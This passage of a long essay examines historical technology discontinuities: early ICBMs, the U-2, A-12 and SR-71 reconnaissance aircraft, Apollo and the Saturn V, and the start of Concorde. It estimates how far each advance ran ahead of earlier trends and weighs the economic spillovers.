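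### What the rivals imply about early arrival

The R-7 flew to Kamchatka fifteen months before the first full-range Atlas flight, and both missiles entered service in 1959. If the American program would have continued unchanged without the Soviet one, the R-7's 500-year jump brought intercontinental missiles forward by only about fifteen months.

Fifteen months probably understates the combined effect of the state programs, because they were not independent. Each government paid for its missile partly out of fear of the other, and the hydrogen bomb gave both a reason to hurry at about the same time. Both programs also drew on the V-2, and the American company that made Atlas's engines had begun by rebuilding and copying the V-2's engine. Without any state program the delay would have been much longer, since no private customer in the 1950s needed a rocket of that size.

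The V-2 had no serious competitor. Dornberger told his superiors that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all developing long-range rockets, but he had no intelligence to support this. The nearest rival was Robert Goddard, an American physicist working with private money and a small staff. Dornberger guessed that Goddard had been about two years behind in 1938, which Neufeld thinks was roughly right. The gap then widened because the German army built a 25-tonne engine and Goddard lacked the means to do the same.

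In the museum interview, Neufeld says the V-2 brought forward ICBMs and space launchers "by as much as a decade". The formula for research effort makes this believable. About ten years passed between von Braun's recruitment and the first successful flight, so a ten-year gain means rocketry advanced twice as fast as it otherwise would have. That takes four times the normal effort if λ is 0.5, or 32 times if λ is 0.2. Since the normal effort in the early 1930s came from a few amateur clubs and Goddard, a program with thousands of staff could easily have exceeded either multiple.

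German funding ended with the country's defeat in 1945, but the work continued almost without interruption. The United States brought in at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists by the 1960s, about a fifth of them in von Braun's group, which later designed the Moon rocket. A descendant of the R-7 carried Yuri Gagarin to 327 kilometers in 1961. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) puts that flight 23 years ahead of the earlier trend in the altitude people had reached.

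Crossing speed has barely changed since the first ICBMs, according to AI Impacts. A missile much faster than about 15,000 knots would go into orbit instead of coming down, so there was little speed left to gain. At the earlier trend of 20 knots a year, crossing speed would have reached the R-7's in about 2440.

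## The U-2, A-12 and SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, 1954 to 1976

In the early 1950s American leaders knew very little about the Soviet bombers and missiles they were trying to match. The Soviet Union hid its bases and weapons plants and guarded its borders so closely that spies learned little, and from 1950 its fighters attacked foreign aircraft that came near. President Eisenhower's scientific advisers wanted photographs of the Soviet interior, which required an aircraft that could fly too high for fighters to reach or too fast for radar operators to follow. Lockheed built the U-2 to fly high, then built the A-12 and its Air Force version, the SR-71, to fly even higher at more than three times the speed of sound.

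### A jet built like a glider

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer, offered the Air Force a high-flying spy plane in 1954, and the Air Force turned it down. According to the Central Intelligence Agency's declassified history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), a small panel under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, then took up the design. In November the panel proposed that the CIA build and deploy the plane within 20 months for $22 million. Eisenhower approved the project on 24 November. He wanted civilians in charge because he considered a flight over Russia by uniformed airmen an act of war.

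The U-2 had to cruise at about 70,000 feet (21 kilometers), where the air is roughly a sixteenth as dense as at sea level. A wing's lift grows with the density of the air and the square of the speed, so a plane must fly about four times as fast there as at sea level to support the same weight. But close to the speed of sound, the airflow over the wings becomes violent. Johnson therefore gave the U-2 long, thin wings and made it as light as possible. As in gliders, he attached the tail with three bolts and fastened the wings to the sides of the body, with no beam running through it. The plane was very fragile. At its maximum altitude, it began to shake at a speed only 6 knots above the speed at which it stalled, and either shaking or stalling could tear off the wings or tail.

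Johnson's engineers started work within a week of Eisenhower's approval, three months before Lockheed had a formal contract. They sat within 50 feet of the assembly line and corrected their drawings in pencil. The CIA specified what the plane had to do and left the details to Lockheed. An Air Force officer diverted some engines meant for tanker aircraft to the project. Shell developed a fuel that would not boil away in thin air. Making it used so much of the raw material for Shell's fly spray that the country ran short of the spray.

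The U-2 first flew on 4 August 1955, a little over eight months after the approval, and passed 65,000 feet in September. A U-2 flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, within the 20 months Land's panel had promised. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that Lockheed delivered the aircraft on time and under budget, though the CIA blacked out the price before releasing their history.

The Air Force already had competing projects, including Bell Aircraft's X-16, whose prototype was due in the spring of 1956. An Air Force officer who compared the Bell, Fairchild and Lockheed designs found them close aerodynamically. Without the CIA's program, the United States would probably have had a similar aircraft within about a year. The Air Force also released 516 balloons with cameras in early 1956, but only 34 brought back useful pictures.

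The U-2 avoided Soviet fighters but not Soviet radar, which tracked it from its first mission. Project officers had expected it to be safe over the Soviet Union for two years at most. The overflights continued for almost four, until a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960.

### Three times the speed of sound

The CIA began looking for a successor to the U-2 in 1956, and the designers settled on an aircraft that radar operators would be unable to follow. Operators tracked aircraft as spots of light on a screen, which faded after each sweep of the antenna. Franklin Rodgers, a radar researcher working with the CIA, calculated that an aircraft flying two or three times as fast as usual would leave a spot too faint and brief to follow, if it also flew at about 90,000 feet and reflected little of the radar's energy.

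Lockheed competed with Convair for the contract. Convair first proposed a small craft that a bomber would launch in flight and that would reach Mach 4.2, or 4.2 times the speed of sound. The Air Force canceled the launch bomber in June 1959. By August both companies were offering aircraft that could take off from a runway and cruise at Mach 3.2. Lockheed asked $96.6 million for twelve, without engines, and Convair asked $121.6 million. Convair's design was harder to see on radar, but Lockheed had delivered the U-2 on time, while the supersonic bomber Convair was building for the Air Force was late and over budget. Lockheed won and signed the contract in February 1960.

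Heat was the main difficulty. Most of the A-12's skin would reach 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit (260 to 315 Celsius) at full speed, according to *Archangel*, a CIA history of the aircraft (Robarge 2012). Aluminum could not withstand that and steel was too heavy, so Lockheed made more than 90 percent of the airframe from a titanium alloy almost as strong as stainless steel at half the weight. The company had to reject most of the early deliveries, and the CIA secretly bought some of the metal from the Soviet Union. Titanium broke ordinary drills. Wing panels welded in summer failed within weeks, while those welded in winter lasted. The engineers traced this to the chlorine that Burbank added to its water in summer, and switched to distilled water for washing the panels.

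The engines also needed air moving much more slowly than the aircraft. Lockheed put a pointed cone, called a spike, in the mouth of each engine to create a shock wave that slowed and compressed the incoming air. The spike moved up to 26 inches to keep the wave in place as the speed changed. Without the spikes, the engines would have produced about 20 percent of the necessary power. When the controls reacted too slowly, the shock wave jumped out of the inlet, the engine lost power, and the aircraft lurched hard enough to smash the pilot's head against the cockpit. This happened between Mach 2.5 and 2.9, and fixing it took more than a year and eventually required a complete redesign of the inlets.

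The fuel tanks reached about 350 degrees Fahrenheit, at which existing fuels would have boiled or exploded. Chemists developed a fuel so hard to light that a match would not ignite it, and the aircraft also used it as a coolant. Nobody found a sealant that could survive the fuel and still stretch as the metal expanded, so the tanks leaked on the ground. Pilots took off with just enough fuel to get airborne, refueled from a tanker, and climbed until the heat closed the gaps.

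| | U-2 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | November 1954 | February 1960 |
| First flight | August 1955 (8 months) | April 1962 (26 months) |
| Ready for missions | June 1956 (19 months) | November 1965 (69 months) |
| Cruising speed | 530 miles an hour | 2,150 miles an hour |
| Planned altitude | about 70,600 feet | 84,500 to 97,600 feet |

The A-12's costs rose as its schedule slipped. By October 1961 the bill had reached $136 million, and the CIA cut its order from twelve aircraft to ten, for $161 million. In November 1963 the CIA's director told President Johnson that the government had spent $400 million and needed another $300 million to complete the fifteen aircraft that the CIA and the Air Force had ordered. That is about $47 million each, compared with $8 million in Lockheed's original offer, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the offer excluded the engines,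 which were among the most troublesome parts.

Robarge credits much of the A-12 program's success to methods carried over from the U-2, such as little paperwork, trust between the CIA and Lockheed, and a willingness to take risks. But the A-12 took more than three times as long as the U-2 to make ready, even with the same company, chief engineer, CIA manager and methods. The U-2 combined an existing engine with a glider's structure, while the A-12 needed a metal, a fuel and an air inlet that nobody had mastered. The methods probably saved time on both aircraft, but not enough to offset the A-12's greater technical difficulty.

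The Air Force ordered its own version, the SR-71, in December 1962, and had 31 on order by August 1963. It was longer and about 15,000 pounds heavier than the A-12, carried a second crew member and more sensors, and flew slightly slower and lower. It first flew in December 1964.

### The official airspeed record

The U-2 flew at ordinary speeds for a jet and does not appear in airspeed records, but the A-12 family does. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers the official records from 1903 to 1976, finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years. It came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft rather than a spy plane, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year, so the flight was 19 years ahead of the trend. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 miles an hour a year.

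The spy planes joined this faster trend near its end. On 1 May 1965 the YF-12A, an Air Force interceptor based on the A-12, set an official record of 2,070 miles an hour, up from the 1,665 a Soviet aircraft had reached in 1962. That gain equals about three years of progress at the trend's rate of 129 miles an hour a year, and nearly three years had passed. Between 1955 and 1962 the record had risen by about 122 miles an hour a year, so other aircraft had already established the faster trend.

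If the change of slope in 1956 is ignored, the YF-12A's gain instead equals about 25 years of progress at the old rate of 16 miles an hour a year, or 22 after subtracting the time that had passed. As with the *Great Eastern*, the number depends almost entirely on when the new trend is taken to begin.

AI Impacts took the records from Wikipedia without checking them. The list includes only crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power, so it excludes the X-15, a rocket plane that was dropped from a bomber and exceeded 4,500 miles an hour in 1967.

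### What secrecy hid

The official speed record lagged behind the fastest aircraft because the CIA could not let outsiders measure the A-12. The A-12 reached Mach 3, or about 2,000 miles an hour, in July 1963, almost two years before the YF-12A set its record. In February 1964 the White House announced an "A-11" that had repeatedly broken the Soviet record in secret. Officials used the name of an earlier design and showed the public the YF-12A interceptor instead of the spy plane. Judging by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A-11 Blazes New Heights in Aircraft Performance*, outsiders had two side-view photographs and a few brief statements.

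President Johnson asked the Defense Department to set an official record, but CIA leaders refused to use an A-12. A record attempt would have delayed testing and risked the aircraft. An international aviation body without security clearance would also have had to certify the result. The Air Force needed more than a year to get the YF-12A ready.

Redating the A-12's speed to 1963 makes little difference to the airspeed trend. The Soviet record, set a year earlier, was 1,665 miles an hour. At the rate of progress of the time, going from that to the A-12's speed of about 2,000 would have taken less than three years, so the A-12 was less than two years ahead of the trend.

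The SR-71 set the last record in the series, 2,193 miles an hour, in July 1976, but an A-12 had already exceeded 2,200 in May 1965. The official record rose by about 11 miles an hour a year between those dates, although the fastest jets did not get any faster.

People also saw the secret aircraft without knowing what they were. At sunset, a U-2 at 60,000 feet could catch the sunlight while an airliner far below was in darkness, and the airliner's pilot would report a fiery object. Pedlow and Welzenbach say that U-2 and A-12 flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s. The CIA kept the details hidden for decades. According to the National Security Archive, the agency circulated Pedlow and Welzenbach's history only in classified form in 1992 and released a heavily censored version of the U-2 chapters in 1998. A fuller text came out after a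 request in 2005.

### Redating the Atlantic crossing

Dates matter much more for the speed of crewed Atlantic crossings. AI Impacts gives the SR-71 a discontinuity of 21 years for a 1974 crossing at 1,569 knots, or about 1,800 miles an hour. The 21 years measure the gain over Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had crossed at 1,035 knots the year before. But the SR-71 had first flown almost ten years before its 1974 crossing. In January 1965 an A-12 flew 3,000 miles, farther than the shortest Atlantic crossing, in 100 minutes, an average of about 1,560 knots.

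AI Impacts counts any craft that could very probably have carried a person across the Atlantic, even if nobody made the trip. Under that rule, the A-12 takes the record in 1965 and should be compared with the subsonic jets of the time.

The size of the jump then depends on the earlier trend, which is poorly documented because AI Impacts found no new records in the fifteen years before Concorde. Suppose the fastest jets of 1958 crossed at about 500 knots, roughly the cruising speed of American bombers. Concorde's score of 19 years then implies that the record had been rising by

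(1,035 − 500) / (19 + 15) ≈ 16 knots a year

At that rate, an aircraft capable of 1,569 knots in 1965 was

(1,569 − 500) / 16 − 7 ≈ 60 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts scores the SR-71 at 21 years, which implies a steeper trend of about 24 knots a year. At that rate, the jump would equal about 37 years of progress.

| Date of the jump | Compared with | Assumed trend | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
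| 1974 | Concorde | 24 knots a year | 21 years |
| 1965 | Subsonic jets | 24 knots a year | 37 years |
| 1965 | Subsonic jets | 16 knots a year | 60 years |

Redating therefore roughly doubles or triples the SR-71's jump. It also removes Concorde's jump, since Concorde was slower than an aircraft that already existed. The SR-71's jump of 37 to 60 years is still moderate on AI Impacts' scale, and the estimate is rough because it assumes a speed of 500 knots.

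Secrecy explains only part of the delay. President Johnson revealed the SR-71 in July 1964, so the Air Force could have used one to set a transatlantic speed record long before 1974. AI Impacts notes that people seem to have cared less about Atlantic crossing times once aircraft held the record. Military services build aircraft for missions, so a record flight may come years after an aircraft is capable of it, or never.

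### Why nobody built a faster one

The A-12 lost its intended mission before it was ready. By 1962 the Soviet Union had a radar, which Western analysts called Tall King, with a computer that could pick out the faint echoes of a fast, high-flying aircraft. Rodgers's idea had depended on a human operator missing those echoes. The loss of Powers's U-2 had also led both Eisenhower and Kennedy to publicly rule out flights over the Soviet Union.

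Satellites could photograph the Soviet Union without risking a pilot's capture. In 1959 Johnson and Richard Bissell, who ran both aircraft projects for the CIA, discussed whether there would be time for another generation of spy planes before satellites took over. They decided there would be "just one round, and not two". When Lockheed signed the A-12 contract in 1960, nobody knew whether the first American photographic satellite, Corona, would be reliable. Robarge writes that by 1965 satellites were good enough to make crewed flights over the Soviet Union unnecessary for strategic intelligence.

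Missiles made spy flights riskier, but enemy fire never brought down the fastest aircraft, the A-12 and the SR-71. They flew nearly 3,600 missions and survived hundreds of attempts. In October 1967 North Vietnam fired at least six missiles at an A-12 flying at Mach 3.1, and a piece of debris lodged in its wing. The better missiles mattered mainly because politicians could not be sure that these aircraft would keep surviving.

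The same kind of engine also had little room left for improvement. The A-12's afterburners ran at about 3,400 degrees Fahrenheit, only 200 degrees below the highest temperature at which its type of fuel could burn. A much faster aircraft would have needed a different engine, such as the ramjets Convair had proposed, and no government had a mission that justified the cost.

Satellites could not replace aircraft completely. They could not respond quickly to a crisis, and clouds over the Baltic kept them from photographing a suspicious group of Soviet missile sites. In January 1968, three days after North Korea seized the American spy ship Pueblo, an A-12 photographed most of the southern part of North Korea. The photographs showed the ship in a bay and no sign that the country was preparing for war.

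That was one of only 29 missions the A-12 flew. Budget officials had objected in 1965 to paying for two similar fleets, and before the first of those missions President Johnson had already decided to retire the CIA's aircraft. The last A-12 went into storage in June 1968. Earlier that year the Air Force had ordered Lockheed to destroy the tooling for the whole family, so nobody could build more without remaking it. The SR-71 flew until 1989 and returned briefly in the 1990s.

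The airspeed record jumped ahead of its earlier trend, which has been catching up since. In 1965 the record was about 68 years ahead of the pre-1955 trend, and that lead has since shrunk to about 14 years. The official list that AI Impacts consulted in 2019 still ended with the SR-71's 1976 flight, and no later jet is known to have beaten it. If the pre-1955 trend had continued, airspeed would reach the SR-71's record around 2041. Much of the lead came from the research aircraft and fighters of the late 1950s, and the spy planes added roughly the last 500 miles an hour.

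The U-2 stayed in service alongside the aircraft meant to replace it. It was much cheaper to operate than the A-12, which needed tankers, stocks of special fuel and several hundred people for each deployment. Once satellites had taken over the most dangerous missions, commanders had less need for speed.

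## Apollo and the Moon landing, 1961 to 1972

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade. At that point the country had sent one astronaut into space, for fifteen minutes. Kennedy mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and a month earlier he had asked for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews had landed by December 1972.

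Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Robotic probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practiced for Apollo, bring the total to $28 billion. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that the budget of NASA, the civilian space agency founded after Sputnik, rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. The 1966 budget was 4.4 percent of federal spending and a little over 0.7 percent of GDP, compared with 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. NASA and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, nine in ten of them at private companies.

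### Decisions that saved time

NASA had to choose a route to the Moon before it could design the spacecraft. The simplest plan was to land one large ship and fly it straight home, but that needed a rocket much bigger than any in development. Another plan used two launches and joined the parts in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander goes down and comes back. NASA chose this plan in July 1962.

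Its advantage was weight. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total change of speed of about 4 kilometers a second. The lander's exhaust left its engines at about 3.05 kilometers a second, so the rocket equation gives

starting mass / final mass = e^(4/3.05) ≈ 3.7

Each tonne taken from lunar orbit to the surface and back needs about 2.7 tonnes of fuel, not counting the tanks. The command module, the cabin that brought the crew back to Earth, weighed nearly 6 tonnes. Leaving it in orbit saved about 15 tonnes of fuel, on a rocket that could send roughly 45 tonnes to the Moon. In return, the astronauts accepted more danger, because nobody could rescue the men in the lander if the two craft failed to meet. In 1962 no one had yet docked two spacecraft, and Gemini astronauts first did so in March 1966.

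The Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, had three stages. Von Braun's design team wanted to test the bottom stage first, with dummy upper stages, and add the real ones on later flights. George Mueller, who took over NASA's crewed flight program in 1963, ordered them to fly all three live stages on the first launch, as the Air Force had done with its Minuteman missile. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines quit early and the third stage would not restart. NASA still put a crew on the third Saturn V, which sent them to orbit the Moon that December, and Apollo 11 flew on the sixth.

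This shortcut depended on extensive ground testing. NASA fired each stage on a test stand before it flew, and engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to make sure the flame would become steady again. Work had also started early on the parts that took longest to develop. The Saturn V's main engine, the F-1, began as an Air Force project in the 1950s, years before Kennedy's speech.

Spending also peaked early, three years before the landing, and The Planetary Society credits this with solving hard problems before they could delay the schedule. But the hurry contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967, which killed three astronauts in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA flew no crew for the next 21 months.

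### Size and cost of the rocket

The weight a rocket can carry to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, is a simple measure of its size. The first three rows of the table give the weight of a satellite that flew, and the others give the rocket's approximate capacity.

| Date | Rocket | Tonnes to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Soviet R-7 | 1.3 |
| May 1960 | R-7 with an added stage | 4.5 |
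| July 1965 | Soviet Proton | 12.2 |
| 1966 | Saturn IB | 20 |
| November 1967 | Saturn V | 120 |
| 1987 | Soviet Energia | 100 |
| 2018 | Falcon Heavy | 64 |
| 2022 | NASA's Space Launch System | 95 |

The Saturn IB was also an Apollo rocket, so the fairest comparison is with the trend between the Soviet rockets of 1960 and 1965. Their payload grew by about 21 percent a year and would have reached 120 tonnes in 1977 at that rate, which puts the Saturn V about ten years ahead. If payload had instead grown by a steady 1.5 tonnes a year, the Saturn V would have been about 70 years ahead. As with penicillin, the exponential is the better guide, but the trend is weak because it rests on only two points.

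Nobody has since flown a rocket with a larger payload than the Saturn V. Growth stopped because few customers had anything that heavy to launch. The exponential trend was bound to break, since by now it would have produced rockets lifting more than a million tonnes. The linear trend, which looked far too slow in 1967, has reached about 104 tonnes, nearly the Saturn V's payload.

Larger rockets also made launches cheaper per kilogram, though not suddenly. The Planetary Society lists spending on each Saturn model in 2025 dollars. Dividing this by the number of launches, and assuming that each one carried a full load, gives a rough cost per kilogram that includes development.

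| Rocket | First flight | Total cost | Launches | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn I | 1961 | $13 billion | 10 | $144,000 |
| Saturn IB | 1966 | $14 billion | 9 | $78,000 |
| Saturn V | 1967 | $80 billion | 13 | $51,000 |

Launch costs had been falling by about 13 percent a year between the first two launchers, and the Saturn V was only about a year ahead of that trend. Earlier launchers make a poor comparison because most were converted missiles, whose development the military had already paid for.

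The Saturn V's average cost would have been lower if NASA had kept flying it. An additional rocket cost around $185 million in 1970, or about $19,000 per kilogram in 2025 dollars. Its replacement, the Space Shuttle, cost roughly $80,000 per kilogram, including development. Launch costs fell sharply only in the 2010s, when SpaceX began landing and reusing the lower stage of its Falcon 9. SpaceX charges customers around $4,000 per kilogram, which may differ from its own costs.

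### The distance record

The greatest distance that people have traveled from Earth shows a much larger jump.

| Date | Flight | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's orbit | 327 km |
| September 1966 | Gemini 11 | 1,370 km |
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 | 377,000 km |
| April 1970 | Apollo 13 | 400,171 km |
| April 2026 | Artemis II | 406,771 km |

The altitude record for crewed spaceflight rose by about 190 kilometers a year between Gagarin's flight and Gemini 11. Apollo 8 reached its altitude about 1,950 years earlier than a linear trend through those two flights would predict, and about 19 years earlier than an exponential one.

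Gravity explains most of the gap between the distances Gemini 11 and Apollo 8 reached from Earth, much as it explains how fast missiles cross the Atlantic. A spacecraft in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometers a second. Speeding up to 8.1 takes it to Gemini 11's height, 10.8 takes it halfway to the Moon, and 10.9 takes it all the way. A rocket that can send people halfway can therefore send them nearly all the way, and there is nothing to visit in between. The first crewed trip beyond Earth orbit was likely to multiply the distance record by hundreds, whenever it came.

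Apollo 13 set a record for human distance from Earth after an explosion on board forced the crew to swing around the far side of the Moon on a wide path home. The record lasted almost 56 years, until four astronauts on Artemis II went 4,101 miles (6,600 kilometers), or 1.6 percent, farther on 6 April 2026, according to NASA. If the exponential trend of the early 1960s had continued, people would have reached the Moon around 1988.

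### The guidance computer and early chips

Apollo's engineers also adopted the integrated circuit, or chip, when it had barely reached the market. A chip puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, so almost the only buyers were builders of missiles and spacecraft, who cared about weight and power. In 1962 the MIT laboratory designing Apollo's guidance computer decided to build it from chips. By 1963 the laboratory had used about 60 percent of the world's supply, according to NASA.

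The price MIT paid for chips fell by roughly 36 percent a year from 1962 to 1969. FAB's *Foundations*, an online history of chipmaking, lists MIT's first order, for 100 chips in February 1962, at $43.50 each. MIT was paying about $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. Some popular accounts give $1,000 for the first chips, which would make the fall far steeper, but an itemized purchase is better evidence. Chips had been on the market for only about a year when MIT started buying, so there is no earlier price trend to compare with.

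MIT's purchases probably sped up the fall in chip prices, but by months rather than years. Manufacturers' costs fall and their quality improves as they produce more. If Apollo bought 60 percent of the early chips, the industry without it would have made only 40 percent as many by the end of 1963. Total output to date was growing about fivefold a year, so the industry would have reached the same total about seven months later. This estimate leaves out any effect Apollo had on other buyers' confidence. MIT tested every shipment and sent back whole lots for a single bad chip, which pushed manufacturers to improve their reliability.

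The Air Force was close behind, ordering chips for its Minuteman II missile in 1962. The US government bought every chip American companies made in 1962, but only a little over a third in 1968, when annual output passed 100 million. FAB puts Apollo's total use at about one million chips, so it accounted for less than 1 percent of those made by the end of 1968. Apollo also froze its design early and kept ordering the same simple chip, so it did little to push companies toward the denser chips that later drove computing.

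### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had put up the first satellite and the first person, but its government did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. It also split the work, giving the landing to Sergei Korolev's bureau, which had built the R-7, and a flight around the Moon to a rival bureau. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, quarreled with Korolev over fuels and refused to build the large engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines, whose engines were so small that the first stage of the Moon rocket, the N1, needed thirty of them, compared with five for the Saturn V's first stage. Korolev died in January 1966, three years before the N1 flew.

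Soviet engineers also tested all the stages together, but to save time and money they never built a stand to fire the complete first stage, so they discovered its faults in flight. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before the first stage had finished burning. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974 and stopped the program when two more rockets were nearly ready.

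The Soviets came much closer to flying around the Moon than to landing on it. In September 1968, three months before Apollo 8, their Zond 5 capsule carried two tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive. Without Apollo, a Soviet crew would probably have made that trip within a year or two. A landing would have taken longer, since the N1 rocket still had not worked five years after Apollo 8.

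An American landing would also have come later without the crash program. NASA's 1959 plan placed it after 1970. The formula for research effort gives a rough estimate of the delay. A tenfold increase in staff, held for eight years, brings progress forward by about 17 years if λ is 0.5 and by about 5 years if λ is 0.2. Both figures are too high, because the staff took until 1965 to grow that much. By this estimate, without Apollo the landing would have come between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. That assumes somebody would have kept paying for the work, which is doubtful, since beating the Soviets was the main reason for it.

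### Did the money spread?

People who want a "moonshot" for some other problem often say that the new technology from Apollo was worth the program's cost. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this claim with American factory data from 1947 to 1992, covering 19 industries in 86 urban counties.

A simple comparison of places with and without NASA contracts would mislead, because NASA sought out companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to decide what counted as space technology. They searched American patents from before 1958 for similar language, which showed which industries in which counties already had the relevant skills. Soviet engineers chose their methods without regard to which American companies were promising, so this measure avoids NASA's own judgement.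 The estimate then compares three differences at once:

effect = (growth of space industries in skilled places − growth of space industries elsewhere) − (the same gap for other industries)

The space industries were electronics and transport equipment, which received 89 percent of the contract money. The skilled and unskilled places had followed almost identical paths before 1958, which supports comparing them.

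Kantor and Whalley said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that companies in the favored industries and places grew by 35 to 50 percent more than others in output, employment and capital. These companies did not become more productive. There were no measurable gains for other industries in the same county or for neighboring counties. The effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although new technology usually takes years to spread.

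The 2023 draft of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* found that a dollar of NASA contracts raised local output by $1.60, about as much as other government spending in the studies it cited. In the version the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, the figure is about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary public spending. The fivefold revision is a reason not to rely on either number. In both versions, NASA contracts did no more for local economies than ordinary spending would have, and Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects "only modest".

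A comparison between places cannot detect a benefit that reached every place equally. If Apollo made chips cheaper, a factory in a county with no NASA contracts could buy them too. The study also covers only manufacturing and excludes NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers. Corrado et al. (2023), in *Space exploration and economic growth*, looked at the national economy and found larger gains from the early decades of space activity than from later work, which they credit with adding about 0.9 percent to GDP over twenty years. National figures can include shared benefits, but they make it harder to separate NASA's effect from everything else that changed in the 1960s.

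The result differs from Gross and Sampat's finding for wartime research, where the funded clusters kept increasing their lead in patents for 25 years. This may be partly because Gross and Sampat counted patents, while Kantor and Whalley measured output and productivity. NASA's patenting did stay high after its budget fell, at 150 to 300 patents a year, compared with 21 in 1961. Kantor also thinks Apollo "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. Wartime radar researchers, by contrast, were working in a field with much more left to discover.

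### When the money stopped

NASA stopped ordering Saturn Vs in 1968, before anyone had landed on the Moon, and canceled three landings in 1970. By the mid-1970s its spending had fallen by more than half. According to the 1973 budget proposal, Apollo had met its objectives and "FY 1974 funding is not required." By 1988 NASA and its contractors employed about 52,000 people, an eighth of the number in 1965. Companies closed the production lines, and the leftover Moon rockets became museum exhibits.

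After Apollo 17, no one left low Earth orbit until Artemis II, more than 53 years later. In the meantime, astronauts flew on the Shuttle and lived on space stations, neither of which required going farther. Penicillin makers found millions of other customers when the Army's orders ended, but the companies that built Apollo had only the US government, which had already achieved its goal of landing people on the Moon.

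NASA's current program, Artemis, has not yet landed astronauts on the Moon. NASA (2026) plans to send the Artemis III crew to low Earth orbit in 2027 to test operations with new landers. The first Artemis landing is due in 2028, 59 years after Apollo's first (Beckinger, 2026, *How NASA’s Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings*). *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts spending up to the first landing at about $290 billion for Apollo and a projected $105 billion for Artemis, both in 2025 dollars, although Artemis engineers also started with what Apollo's had learned.

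One of the new landers is a version of SpaceX's Starship, a rocket meant to carry 100 tonnes or more to orbit and return both of its stages for reuse. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that it first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, carrying 26 satellites. They probably weighed less than half the Saturn V's maximum load. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reports that the booster was lost. SpaceX has not yet reflown an upper stage. If it can do that cheaply and often, Starship will be cheaper than the Saturn V long before anyone needs to launch a payload heavier than Apollo's.

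## Concorde and supersonic passenger travel, 1962 to 2003

Britain and France developed Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in the same years as Apollo. The two governments paid for the development and expected the aircraft to earn money through sales to airlines around the world. Concorde flew commercially from 1976 to 2003, carrying about 100 passengers at Mach 2. Its engineers met most of their technical goals, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it.

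### A treaty without an exit

In 1959 a British committee recommended a supersonic airliner for about 150 passengers with a range of 3,450 miles, enough to fly from London to New York, according to *Concorde revisited* (Owen, 2002). Britain needed a partner to share the cost. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that American unwillingness to work with Britain weakened Britain's position in 1961 and helped push it towards France. Britain also applied that year to join the European Economic Community, where France had a veto.

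Some ministers knew in 1962 that Concorde would not compete with subsonic jets, and the defence minister expected development to cost more than forecast, according to *Concorde memories*, a letter in The Independent about that year's Cabinet papers. Supporters argued, as FlightGlobal's *Supersonic Decision* sets out, that a supersonic airliner was "going to come for certain", so Britain had to build one or drop out of advanced air transport.

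Britain and France signed the *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) on 29 November 1962, and it took effect the same day. Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* reproduces its main principle, an equal split of work, spending and sales proceeds. British companies would do two-thirds of the engine development and 40 percent of the airframe. An MP asked that day how many sales the project needed to break even, according to Hansard (1962), the record of British parliamentary debates.

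The treaty had no break clause, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1973), and no provision for one country to continue alone. When a Labour government took office in 1964, it faced a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel Concorde. *A Treaty too Far?* explains that ministers then found they were bound by an international treaty rather than a commercial contract. France might claim heavy penalties, which could make leaving cost more than staying. Another Labour government considered cancelling in 1974, a crisis described in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, but agreed with France to finish sixteen production aircraft. Neither Britain nor France could safely stop paying for Concorde on its own, whereas Congress could cut Apollo's budget in any year.

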